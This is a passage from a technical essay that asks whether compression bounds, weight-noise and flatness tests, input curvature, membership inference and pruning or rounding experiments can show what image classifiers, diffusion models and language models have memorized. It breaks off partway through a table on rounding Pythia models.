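Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss barely changes while the weight stays within 0.1 of its trained value. The weight can then be rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.2, which leaves 11 possible values, so storing it takes about 3.5 bits. If the weight must stay within 0.001 of its trained value, there are 1,001 possible values, and storing it takes about 10 bits. A million such weights would take about 3.5 million bits with the wider tolerance and 10 million with the narrower one, provided the network tolerates all the rounding errors at once.

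To turn bits into a guarantee, choose a code that gives each of 2ᵏ networks its own string of k bits, and choose it before seeing the n training examples. For any one of these networks, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far luck can lower the training error rate. The probability that the error rate on new data exceeds it by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to any of the 2ᵏ networks is therefore at most 2ᵏe^(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

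$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The code has to come first because otherwise anyone could invent one in which a network that memorized everything has the one-bit name "0".

For a network that sorts images into two classes, trained on a million examples and described in 400,000 bits (50 kilobytes), the bound is about 0.372 with δ = 0.05. If the network fits its training data perfectly, its error on new images is at most 37.2%, which is better than guessing.

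Suppose the labels are random. Listing them takes about one bit each, so k is about 1,000,000 and the bound rises to 0.589. This bound is useless because guessing gives an error of 0.5.

Finally, suppose the 400,000-bit network also stores 100 odd labels. Picking out one image in a million takes 20 bits and its label takes one more, so the description grows by 2,100 bits. The bound rises only from 0.372 to 0.373. Measuring the gap exactly would hardly help to detect these labels, because 100 examples with a memorization score of 1 add 0.0001 to the average over a million. A small gap therefore does not rule out memorized items.

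### Weight noise as a distribution over networks

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single network with a probability distribution Q over networks. For a weight-noise test, Q is the trained network plus random noise. A second distribution P, fixed before training, describes which networks seem likely in advance. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give one standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

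$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

where R is the error rate on new data and R̂ the error rate on the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), takes the place of k ln 2. It measures how much more information it takes to specify a network from Q than P already supplies.

Suppose P adds noise of size s to the starting weights θ₀, and Q adds noise of size σ to the trained weights θ. For d weights,

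$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left[d\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)+\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{s^2}\right]$$

When σ is much smaller than s, halving σ adds about one bit per weight to the divergence. This is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's precision argument stated as a theorem. A network that tolerates large noise and has stayed close to its starting weights has a small divergence.

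Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach to get informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the weights and the noise on each weight to make the bound as small as possible. The table compares two networks with the same design and 600 hidden units each.

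| | True labels | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training error without noise | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Training error with noise | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error with noise | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on test error with noise | 16.1% | Over 100% |

The divergence for true labels is about 7,400 bits for 471,000 weights. For random labels it is 39 times as large. An auditor would hope for this kind of difference, and the calculation used no test data.

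However, the random labels contain only 55,000 bits, and the divergence for that network is about 290,000, so most of the divergence cannot be memorized labels. Dziugaite and Roy note that the search could ideally have discarded the labels, which would have raised the training error to nearly 50% and brought the divergence close to zero. The size of the divergence therefore depends partly on where the search ended. An auditor would also need the network's random starting weights, which developers may not keep.

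The rescaling objection matters less here than it did for sharpness. The theorem holds for every choice of Q at once, so a badly scaled copy of the network gives a loose but still valid bound, and the auditor can use whichever rescaled copy gives the smallest one.

With Gaussian noise, the bound covers the average error of the noisy copies, not the error of the trained network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that this isn't true of all PAC-Bayes bounds. If Q puts all its probability on one network with a k-bit description, the divergence is k ln 2 and the result is close to the simple bound.

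### Compressing a network layer by layer

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues showed how stability under noise makes a network compressible. They added noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the layer's normal input and shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

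Their compression method exploits this. Before training, they fix a set of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1. To compress a layer's weight matrix, they record how strongly it overlaps with each random matrix, then rebuild an approximation from those overlaps alone. The error resembles Gaussian noise, so the later layers shrink it too. The more these layers shrink the error, the fewer overlaps the method needs.

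The main measure of stability is the layer cushion. For a layer with weight matrix A, it is the largest number μ for which

$$\mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|x\|\le\|Ax\|$$

holds for every input x that the training examples produce at that layer. Here ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A large cushion means that the layer amplifies real inputs more than it amplifies random noise. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant leaves the cushion unchanged.

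Arora and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, one with true labels and one with shuffled labels. Both fitted all their training labels, but the first scored 77.22% on new images and the second scored 9.86%. The network with true labels had larger layer cushions and lost less of the signal at its ReLU units, both of which help compression. This supports premise 2 for entirely arbitrary labels, as the deletion experiments of Morcos and colleagues do, but the comparison used only one network of each kind.

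Compression varied greatly between layers. In VGG-19, several later layers needed only about 1% to 3% as many numbers as they have weights, but one early layer needed nearly six times as many numbers as it has weights. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show which layers compress well but do not give a numerical guarantee.

Arora and colleagues' theorem covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to the original network.

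The proof requires the cushion to hold for every training example, so a single unusual example could make it very small. Arora and colleagues point out that one can drop a small share of outliers and add that share to the bound. Dropping 0.1% of the examples therefore adds only 0.001 to the bound. If the memorized examples are among those dropped, the theorem's stability conditions no longer apply to them.

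### Tighter bounds for image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports the first informative bounds at a practical scale, obtained with standard methods for compressing networks, but calls them "far from tight". For a sharp bound, a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have to compress to about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the compressed size the method achieved.

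Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further by restricting training. They adjusted far fewer numbers than there are weights, and a fixed random matrix converted those numbers into changes to all the weights. They rounded the numbers to a few learned levels and gave the common levels shorter codes. Their best MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes. The resulting bounds on test error were 11.6% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet, compared with error rates of 90%, 90% and 99.9% for guessing.

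When the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled, every bound was 100%. Networks with few adjustable parameters could not fit the shuffled labels, and those with enough parameters to fit them were larger than the training data even after compression.

Pretraining on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%, because the code had to describe only the changes made after pretraining. An auditor using this bound could miss anything the network memorized during pretraining, since that is part of the starting point and adds nothing to the bound. Using part of the CIFAR-10 training data to build the starting point lowered the bound to 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues show that this approach differs little from testing a network on held-out data, which the auditor lacks.

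Zhang and Louis examined why these bounds are tight. As they enlarged the training set, the divergence barely changed for either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The compressed network's error on its training data was large and rose toward the test error. The bound was therefore close to the test error mainly because the compressed network fitted its training data poorly. The method may explain the flat divergence, since the length of the code depends largely on the number of adjustable values and rounding levels.

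This limits what we can learn from the bound about the original network. If the original memorized an odd label and the compressed copy gets that label wrong, the copy has lost the memorization the auditor was looking for.

### Bounds for language models

Language models are harder to compress enough to give a useful bound, because they have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) counts each 1,024 tokens of text as one example. Its best bound for GPT-2 came from training only a small number of values that control changes to the weights. Under that bound, the model's most likely next token is wrong at most 96.17% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. For GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way, the bound was 100%.

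The compression also damaged the model badly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) includes a sample of the model's text, which is a jumble of short words. This later paper counts each token as an example, which makes n far larger and allows gentler compression. Its best bound is for a GPT-2 with rounded weights that still writes coherent text.

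Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. For a model with N weights, D training tokens and b bits per weight, they calculate a complexity

$$C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

and limit the gap in average loss to

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+(\text{rise in training loss from rounding})$$

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. With 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.1 and the bound is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss itself is about 2 nats, and guessing gives about 11. They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family with public training data and saved checkpoints, at 4 bits per weight. The bound improved as the models grew.

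In this bound, "new data" means a next token redrawn after the same training text, not a new document. The bound compares the expected loss on that redrawn token with the loss on the actual one.

Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which tightens the bound. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bits per weight, C falls from about 0.14 at 20 tokens per weight to 0.0015 for this model. But suppose the model memorized a book of 100,000 tokens that appeared 100 times in its training data. The copies make up less than one token in a million, so even if the expected loss on a fresh token is 5 nats higher throughout the book, the average gap rises by only about 0.000003 nats. The term C ln V alone is thousands of times larger.

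Compression limits the total amount a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues define unintended memorization as the number of bits a model saves in describing a training item, beyond what knowledge of the general source would save. They prove that, for independent items, total unintended memorization across a training set cannot exceed the information in the model. A network described in 400,000 bits could therefore store at most about 19,000 odd labels at 21 bits each, so the limit still allows many memorized items.

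Language models have room to memorize a great deal of text. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight came from training models on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn, until the amount they stored stopped growing. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits. A 50-token passage takes about 144 bits at 2 nats per token, so the model could hold about 200 million such passages if it stored nothing else.

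Those experiments also suggest that memorization uses only a fraction of each weight's digits. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity for random data only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Memorization can therefore require many bits in total without requiring high precision in each weight. A later section takes up the separate question of whether rounding a finished model erases memorized text.

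### When compression fails

The theorems establish that a short description implies a small gap. A network without a known short description could still have a small gap, and Lotfi and colleagues explicitly make no claim that it would have a large one.

An untrained network is the simplest counterexample. It has never seen any data, yet a standard compression program can barely shrink its weights because they are random numbers. As Finzi and colleagues note, the network's design and a random seed are enough to regenerate every weight.

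Compression can also fail for technical reasons. Finzi and colleagues left out the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights, because their rounding method did not work on it. They suspected that a drop in the learning rate was the cause, since this was the only checkpoint from the end of training. An auditor could therefore mistake an effect of the training schedule for evidence of memorization.

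Better compression methods do not remove this problem. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest description in general, so an auditor can never be sure that no shorter one exists. Even if the shortest description is long, the network may have learned a complicated rule rather than memorized its training data.

### The volume of low-loss weights

The *local learning coefficient* describes compressibility without choosing a particular compression method. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different weights give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε,

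$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number that gives a smaller correction.

*Interpreting Complexity* illustrates the exponent with a single weight. If the loss rises as the square of the distance u from the trained value, the acceptable range has length 2√ε, so λ is ½. If it rises as u⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. With d weights, λ is d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ.

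Specifying a smaller region takes more bits. Apart from the correction, halving the tolerance ε adds λ bits to the description, so a network with a smaller λ is easier to compress. Rescaling the weights changes c but not λ. In the two-weight network used earlier, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although plain noise does fifty times as much damage at the second setting.

Researchers cannot calculate λ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it with a random walk. Starting from the trained weights, they repeatedly add noise, take a step that lowers the loss and pull the weights back toward the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the walk, multiplied by a constant. This is a weight-noise test, but the walk moves less in directions where the loss rises steeply.

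The pull toward the start brings back some dependence on scale. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used settings for which, if the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h contributes

$$\frac{h}{2(h+10)}$$

to the estimate. A very steep direction contributes almost the correct ½, but a gentle one contributes far less. By this formula, the two-weight network would score about 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), though its true coefficient is ½ at both.

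Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with compressibility in Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At many checkpoints, they found the fewest rounding levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, that number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² was at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear fit).

They also tested Gaussian noise. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less of it. With noise of a fixed size, the relationship was less clear, probably because the weights changed in size during training. This supports using proportional noise to measure compressibility.

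The result from Urdshals and colleagues is weaker evidence about memorization, because they did not measure which passages the models had memorized. The coefficient and the number of rounding levels needed both generally rose during training, much as fragility did in Springer and colleagues' models. Estimates of the coefficient also depend on the settings of the random walk, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that these estimates may be far from the true values.

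Rare items pose the same difficulty here as in the bounds. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) breaks the patterns in a body of text into components of different strengths and proves, under certain assumptions, that the estimates are insensitive to components below some threshold. A passage that appears once in a huge dataset could easily fall below that threshold.

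Tracking each input separately avoids the averaging. *Interpreting Complexity* describes a small network trained on MNIST with 10% of the labels wrong. During the random walk, the loss rose significantly more on the mislabeled images than on the others. A simple linear model identified the mislabeled images with more than 95% accuracy from each image's loss at every step, though it first had to be trained on examples known to be mislabeled. In a second network, trained without deliberate errors, the highest-scoring digits were mostly misshapen or ambiguous. Feldman's theory suggests that a network may memorize such digits, but a general rule could also be fragile on them because they lie close to the boundary between two classes.

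## Robust networks that still memorize individual examples

Compression bounds and average noise tests can miss a small number of memorized examples. If memorizing rare cases improves accuracy, as Feldman argues, a test that penalizes memorization can also give the less accurate network a better score.

### When the better network memorizes more

Suppose 90% of all images belong to common types that any network can learn as rules, and the other 10% to 1,000 rare types, each making up 0.01% of the data. In a training set of 10,000 images, about 368 of the rare types appear once, another 368 do not appear at all, and the rest appear at least twice. One network learns only the common types, while a second also memorizes the rare images and recognizes new images of any rare type it has seen.

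| | Learns only common types | Also memorizes rare images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 96.3% |
| Generalization gap | 0 points | 3.7 points |
| Average memorization score | 0 | 0.037 |

The first network has no gap and no memorization, but it makes nearly three times as many errors on new images, so low memorization does not guarantee high accuracy.

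The example assumes that a rare image helps the network recognize others of its type. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later argument from information theory that also concludes that high accuracy requires memorizing such single examples. It adds that it is unclear how far these results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorized rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

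*SoK* (2023), another survey, points out that mislabeled images and useful rare ones both get high memorization scores. To separate them, researchers apply Feldman's subtraction to a test image instead of the training example itself. A training example's *influence* on a test image is how much the chance of classifying that image correctly falls when the example is left out of training. A mislabeled photograph can have a memorization score near 1 and almost no influence on any test image. Feldman and Zhang found that many memorized examples improved accuracy on test images that looked like them.

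### Flat minima and membership inference

*Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained with ordinary SGD and with SAM, which seeks flat minima by lowering the worst loss near the current weights. Membership inference was easier on the networks trained with SAM, whereas it should have been harder if flat minima meant little memorization.

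Kim and colleagues used two main kinds of attack. In a confidence attack, the attacker labels an image as training data if the network gives its top class a probability above a cutoff. They set the cutoff using half of the training and test data and measured accuracy on the other half, where guessing would score 50%. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, requires more computation. The attacker trains 255 other networks on random halves of the data, then checks whether the target network's confidence in an image looks more like that of the networks trained on the image or that of the networks that were not.

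| | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy, confidence attack | 96.0% | 96.7% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy of the attack | 59.4% | 61.6% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| Test accuracy, LiRA | 92.3% | 93.1% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| ROC AUC of LiRA | 0.730 | 0.764 | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| Training images LiRA finds at a 0.1% false positive rate | 8.8% | 12.5% | 27.0% | 31.0% |

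Test accuracy was lower in the LiRA experiments because each network trained on only half of the data. The SAM networks were more accurate and easier to attack in every comparison. Results were similar on shopping records, hospital records and retinal photographs, with a few small exceptions among the hospital records.

#### What SAM memorized

Kim and colleagues also calculated memorization scores for SAM on CIFAR-100, because successful membership inference does not by itself show that a network memorized more in Feldman's sense. Compared with the scores Feldman and Zhang had published for SGD, fewer images scored near zero under SAM, and the increase was spread over the rest of the range. The two sets of scores came from separate projects, so other differences in training may account for part of the increase.

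The tiger images that SAM memorized more strongly than SGD were clear but unusual, such as close-ups of the head, tigers in water and groups of tigers. Both methods strongly memorized odder images, like a tiger with shiny paws on a pitch-black background. The increase was not concentrated near 1, which is where it should have been if SAM were simply storing more noise.

Kim and colleagues then asked which test images SAM got right more often. For each test image, they used entropy to measure how evenly influence was spread over the 500 training images of the same class. The entropy would be 0 if one training image had all the influence, and ln 500, or about 6.2, if all 500 shared it equally. Most of SAM's advantage came from test images that depended on a handful of training images, such as a white tiger. SGD was very slightly better on the test images that no single training image affected.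 SAM's extra accuracy and its extra memorization therefore seem to have the same source, as Feldman's argument would predict.

#### Less variable answers on new images

The second part of the explanation is that SGD networks were extremely confident about more images outside the training data than SAM networks were. A confidence attack makes mistakes on such images, so training images were harder to pick out with SGD networks.

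Kim and colleagues analyze the effect in a linear model with more weights than training examples. Let X hold the training inputs, y their target values and Σ the covariance of the inputs. They compare the solutions of

$$\min_\theta\ \theta^{\top}(I+\gamma\Sigma)\,\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad X\theta=y$$

With γ = 0, the solution is the exact fit with the smallest weights, which represents SGD. A positive γ adds a penalty on directions of high curvature and represents SAM. Both solutions fit every training example exactly. On new inputs, the output has variance θᵀΣθ. Kim and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a small positive γ lowers this variance with high probability.

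Suppose every training example has an output of 2 or −2, and the attacker flags any example whose output is at least that far from zero. If outputs on new inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the attacker wrongly flags 4.6% of them, but if the standard deviation is 0.8, it wrongly flags only 1.2%. Membership inference gets easier even though the network's outputs on its training examples have not changed.

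The theorem has limited implications for sharpness because, in a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian is the same at every setting of the weights. Plain weight noise would raise the loss of the two solutions equally, so an auditor's noise test could not tell them apart.

#### How flat the networks were

Kim and colleagues measured flatness directly only on CIFAR-100. They estimated the trace of the Hessian for networks trained with SGD, SAM and their own method, Sharp, which lowers the loss at the current weights while raising it nearby.

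| Training on CIFAR-100 | Trace of the Hessian | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the confidence attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp | 1,557 | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| SGD | 308 | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| SAM | 84 | 81.6% | 79.1% |

The same small amount of weight noise would raise the loss about 18 times as much in the Sharp network as in the SAM network, by the noise formula given earlier. An auditor who treated fragility as a sign of memorization would rank the three networks in the reverse order of how much their training data leaked.

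Three caveats apply to the Sharp result. A method that rewards high loss near the current weights may also make the network less confident on its training images, which would weaken the attack regardless of what the network had stored. The plain trace also depends on the scale of the weights. Finally, SAM may not have produced flat networks on CIFAR-10, since Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it made ResNet-18 sharper there by two measures that do not depend on the scale of whole layers.

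The comparison between SAM and SGD on CIFAR-100 is better evidence, because it measures flatness, membership inference and memorization. It contradicts the claim that the flatter of two networks has memorized less. It does not show that flatness causes memorization, and the trace differed nearly fourfold while attack accuracy differed by only two points. It also does not undermine the deletion results of Morcos and colleagues, who compared networks trained in the same way on true and shuffled labels. But an auditor who does not know the optimizer cannot assume that a flat network has memorized little.

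### Training for noisy hardware

Some developers deliberately make networks robust to weight noise. Analog chips can run networks with less energy than digital chips, but they store weights as physical conductances, which vary and drift. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) prepared networks for such chips by adding new random noise to the weights at each training step. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so rescaling the weights could not make a network look robust.

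The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with and without noise of size 0.05 on the finished weights.

| Training | No noise | Noise of 0.05 | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 79.3% | 56.2% | 23.1 points |
| SAM with a radius of 0.3 | 80.3% | 66.5% | 13.8 points |
| SGD with noise of 0.05 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 8.3 points |
| SGD with noise of 0.08 | 77.1% | 71.0% | 6.1 points |

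The network trained with the most noise lost about a quarter as much accuracy as the ordinary one, although it was less accurate to begin with. It may have memorized less, because noise during training could erase finely tuned details. Jacobson and colleagues measured accuracy and loss but not memorization, so their results don't show whether it did. An auditor with only the two finished networks couldn't tell how much of the difference came from memorizing less and how much from learning to tolerate noise.

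Jacobson and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training. Under SGD, accuracy without noise rose until the end, but accuracy with noise peaked earlier and then fell, much as Springer and colleagues saw in language models. With enough noise in training, the decline disappeared. SAM delayed the peak but did not prevent the decline at any radius.

Noise training extends beyond small image classifiers. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to transformers for analog chips. *Beyond Noise* (2026) describes a method that draws the noise level at random during training so that the network tolerates a range of levels. An auditor who tests at a noise level the developer did not use may therefore still fail to expose the effect.

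### Images that change under pruning

A test can also look for individual examples on which damage to the network has an unusual effect, instead of judging the network as a whole. Hooker, Courville and colleagues did this with pruning in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 ordinary networks and 30 pruned ones at each level of pruning, and picked out the test images for which the most common prediction differed between the two groups.

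On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the most common prediction changed for 5,136 of the 50,000 test images. Even unpruned networks classified only about 40% of these images correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected.

| Description | Affected by pruning | Not affected |
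| --- | --- | --- |
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects in the image | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |

This fits Feldman and Zhang's expectation that compression limits memorization and reduces accuracy most on underrepresented groups. But these were test images, so the networks could not have memorized them. Many were fragile because more than one label was reasonable. Hooker and colleagues also removed weights gradually during training, which let the remaining weights adjust. Their results show which images need a large network, and an auditor who prunes a finished network might affect different images.

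Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with pruning. When the weights were stored in 16 bits, accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, yet the most common prediction changed for 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 that changed when 30% of the weights were removed. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each method, and if 30 networks are split almost evenly over an image, another 30 can easily have a different majority. Chance clearly doesn't explain all the changes when 90% of the weights were pruned, but it may explain most of them at 30%.

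### Curvature around an example

A network can also be sensitive to small changes in the example itself. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves as the pixels of a training image change. This is curvature in the input, whereas sharpness is curvature in the weights. If H_x is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, their measure is

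$$\mathrm{Curv}(x)=\mathbb{E}_v\,\|H_x v\|^2$$

where each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random. It equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H_x. Rescaling the weights does not affect it, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

Garg and colleagues averaged the measure over every epoch (pass through the training data) of a single training run and compared it with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 means the two are proportional. It was 0.90 on the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images.

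These figures are hard to interpret because two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity. If both lists are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity is about 0.75. If one is instead nearly constant, as the scores of the most memorized images may be, it is about 0.87. Real curvature scores are more skewed, which lowers the similarity expected by chance, but a rank correlation would still have been more informative.

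The test on deliberately mislabeled images is more convincing. When 1% of the labels were wrong, curvature separated the mislabeled images from the rest with an ROC AUC of 1.00 on MNIST, 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. When 10% were wrong, the AUCs were 1.00, 0.93 and 0.84, and Confident Learning, an existing method for finding label errors, did slightly better on both CIFAR datasets.

High curvature also revealed errors already in the data. When training used no weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. The memorization scores had not revealed these pairs. If two copies are identical, a network must give them the same label, so their high curvature may reflect the conflict rather than a memorized label.

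*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an example's memorization score cannot exceed a multiple of its input curvature plus an offset. If both the curvature and the offset are small, the network cannot have memorized the example strongly, but high curvature only leaves the possibility open. Garg and colleagues' scores also require checkpoints from throughout training, which an auditor with only the finished network would not have.

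### A membership test that uses the weights

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, return to curvature in the weights and use it to test one record at a time. Their Inverse Hessian Attack combines the record's loss with an estimate of how the trained weights would move if that record counted for more. For a record z with loss ℓ(z), the direction and size of the move depend on

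$$s(z)=H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The attack uses the length of s and its alignment with the same quantity for all the other training records combined. At the end of training, the gradients of the training records roughly cancel out, so the gradient of z should oppose the sum of the others if z was a training record, but there is no reason to expect this otherwise.

| Attack (ROC AUC) | Shopping records | Odd or even digits | Clothing images |
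| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss alone | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Hessian and the record's own gradient | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| LiRA, with 127 other networks | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 13.7% of the training records in the shopping data, while LiRA found 4.7%. The weights therefore contain evidence about individual records that these attacks on the network's outputs did not extract.

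A test based on random noise would miss most of this evidence, because it averages over directions. On a smaller set of shopping records, Suri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.59 using only the length of s, 0.70 using only alignment, and 0.78 using both. In the table, the attack that used the Hessian without the other training records did no better than the loss.

The Inverse Hessian Attack also needs information that most auditors lack. The auditor must know every other record in the training set, and the attack performs far worse without them. The full score uses the learning rate and other training settings as well. Computing the Hessian took 43 minutes for the shopping records network, which had only about 22,500 weights. An approximation that avoided computing the Hessian took 85 seconds per record. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries.

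### Whether a model memorizes and which examples are fragile

A measure that works for a whole model may fail on its individual examples. Diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture, sometimes reproduce a training image. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested input curvature both on whole models and on individual examples. They trained diffusion models on between 128 and 10,240 images and generated 10,000 pictures at various stages of training. They counted a picture as copied if it was much closer to one training image than to the next closest.

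As training continued, average curvature around the training images rose along with the share of copied pictures. Curvature began rising before copying did, so its rise did not show when copying started. A better sign was the difference between curvature on training images and on held-out images, which grew as copying accelerated. An auditor could not measure this difference without images known to be outside the training set. Loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so it could not be used to detect the copying.

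The results for single images were mixed. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature on average than the others. Later, when a model trained on 128 faces reproduced all of them, its high average curvature correctly identified it as a model that memorized, but an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

The opposite mistake is to treat an example's fragility as evidence that the model memorized it. The affected images in Hooker and colleagues' study were fragile even though they were not in the training data. To attribute a training image's fragility to memorization, an auditor has to know how a model that never trained on the image would treat it.

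Sule and colleagues use this comparison to define a new memorization score, the change in the log-probability of generating an image when it is added to the training data. They derive a bound on the score that depends on the distance to the nearest other training image and on the curvature around the image in a model trained without it. An auditor can measure curvature in the finished model, but if that model trained on the image, the bound requires the curvature from a different model trained without it.

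## What pruning and rounding remove from language models

Language models can recite memorized text, so an experimenter can test the fragility argument one passage at a time. The experimenter rounds or prunes the weights, prompts the model with the opening of a training passage and checks whether it still produces the rest. Recitation often fails before general language ability declines much, but the cause is harder to establish. Recitation may fail because the text was memorized, or because any damaged model would struggle to produce dozens of tokens without a mistake.

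### Rounding the weights

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an early test on a model with 600,000 weights, whose training text contained one planted sentence with a random nine-digit number. Its measure of memorization, called *exposure*, depends on how highly the model ranks the planted number among the billion possible numbers, and reaches its maximum of about 30 when the planted number ranks first. Rounding every 32-bit weight to 8 bits, or 256 possible values, raised the loss from 1.18 to 1.19. The model still ranked the planted number first, and the experimenters could still extract it. The rounded weights took up about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 1.7 for the compressed training text, so the model was not storing a complete copy of the text.

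In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested larger models and coarser rounding. The study used Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, for which public lists of memorized passages exist. Each passage was 64 tokens long. Sasi prompted the model with the first 32 tokens, generated the next 32 by taking the most likely token each time, and counted a success only if all 32 matched the original.

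Sasi repeated this at 32, 16 and 8 bits of precision and in two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4. The largest model did not fit in memory at 32 bits, so its comparison starts at 16. To distinguish a model that has lost a passage from one that no longer works, Sasi also measured perplexity at each level on Wikipedia text and on the Pile, Pythia's training data.

To compare the two kinds of damage, Sasi defines *selectivity* as

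$$s=\frac{\ln m}{\ln c}$$

The share of recitation that survives rounding, m, is the rate of exact matches after rounding divided by the rate before. The share of capability that survives, c, is the perplexity before rounding divided by the perplexity after. A selectivity above 1 is supposed to mean that recitation declines faster than capability.

| Model and precision | Exact matches | Perplexity on the Pile | Recitation kept | Capability kept | Selectivity |
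| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million, 32 bits | 75.6% | 12.27 | – | – | – |
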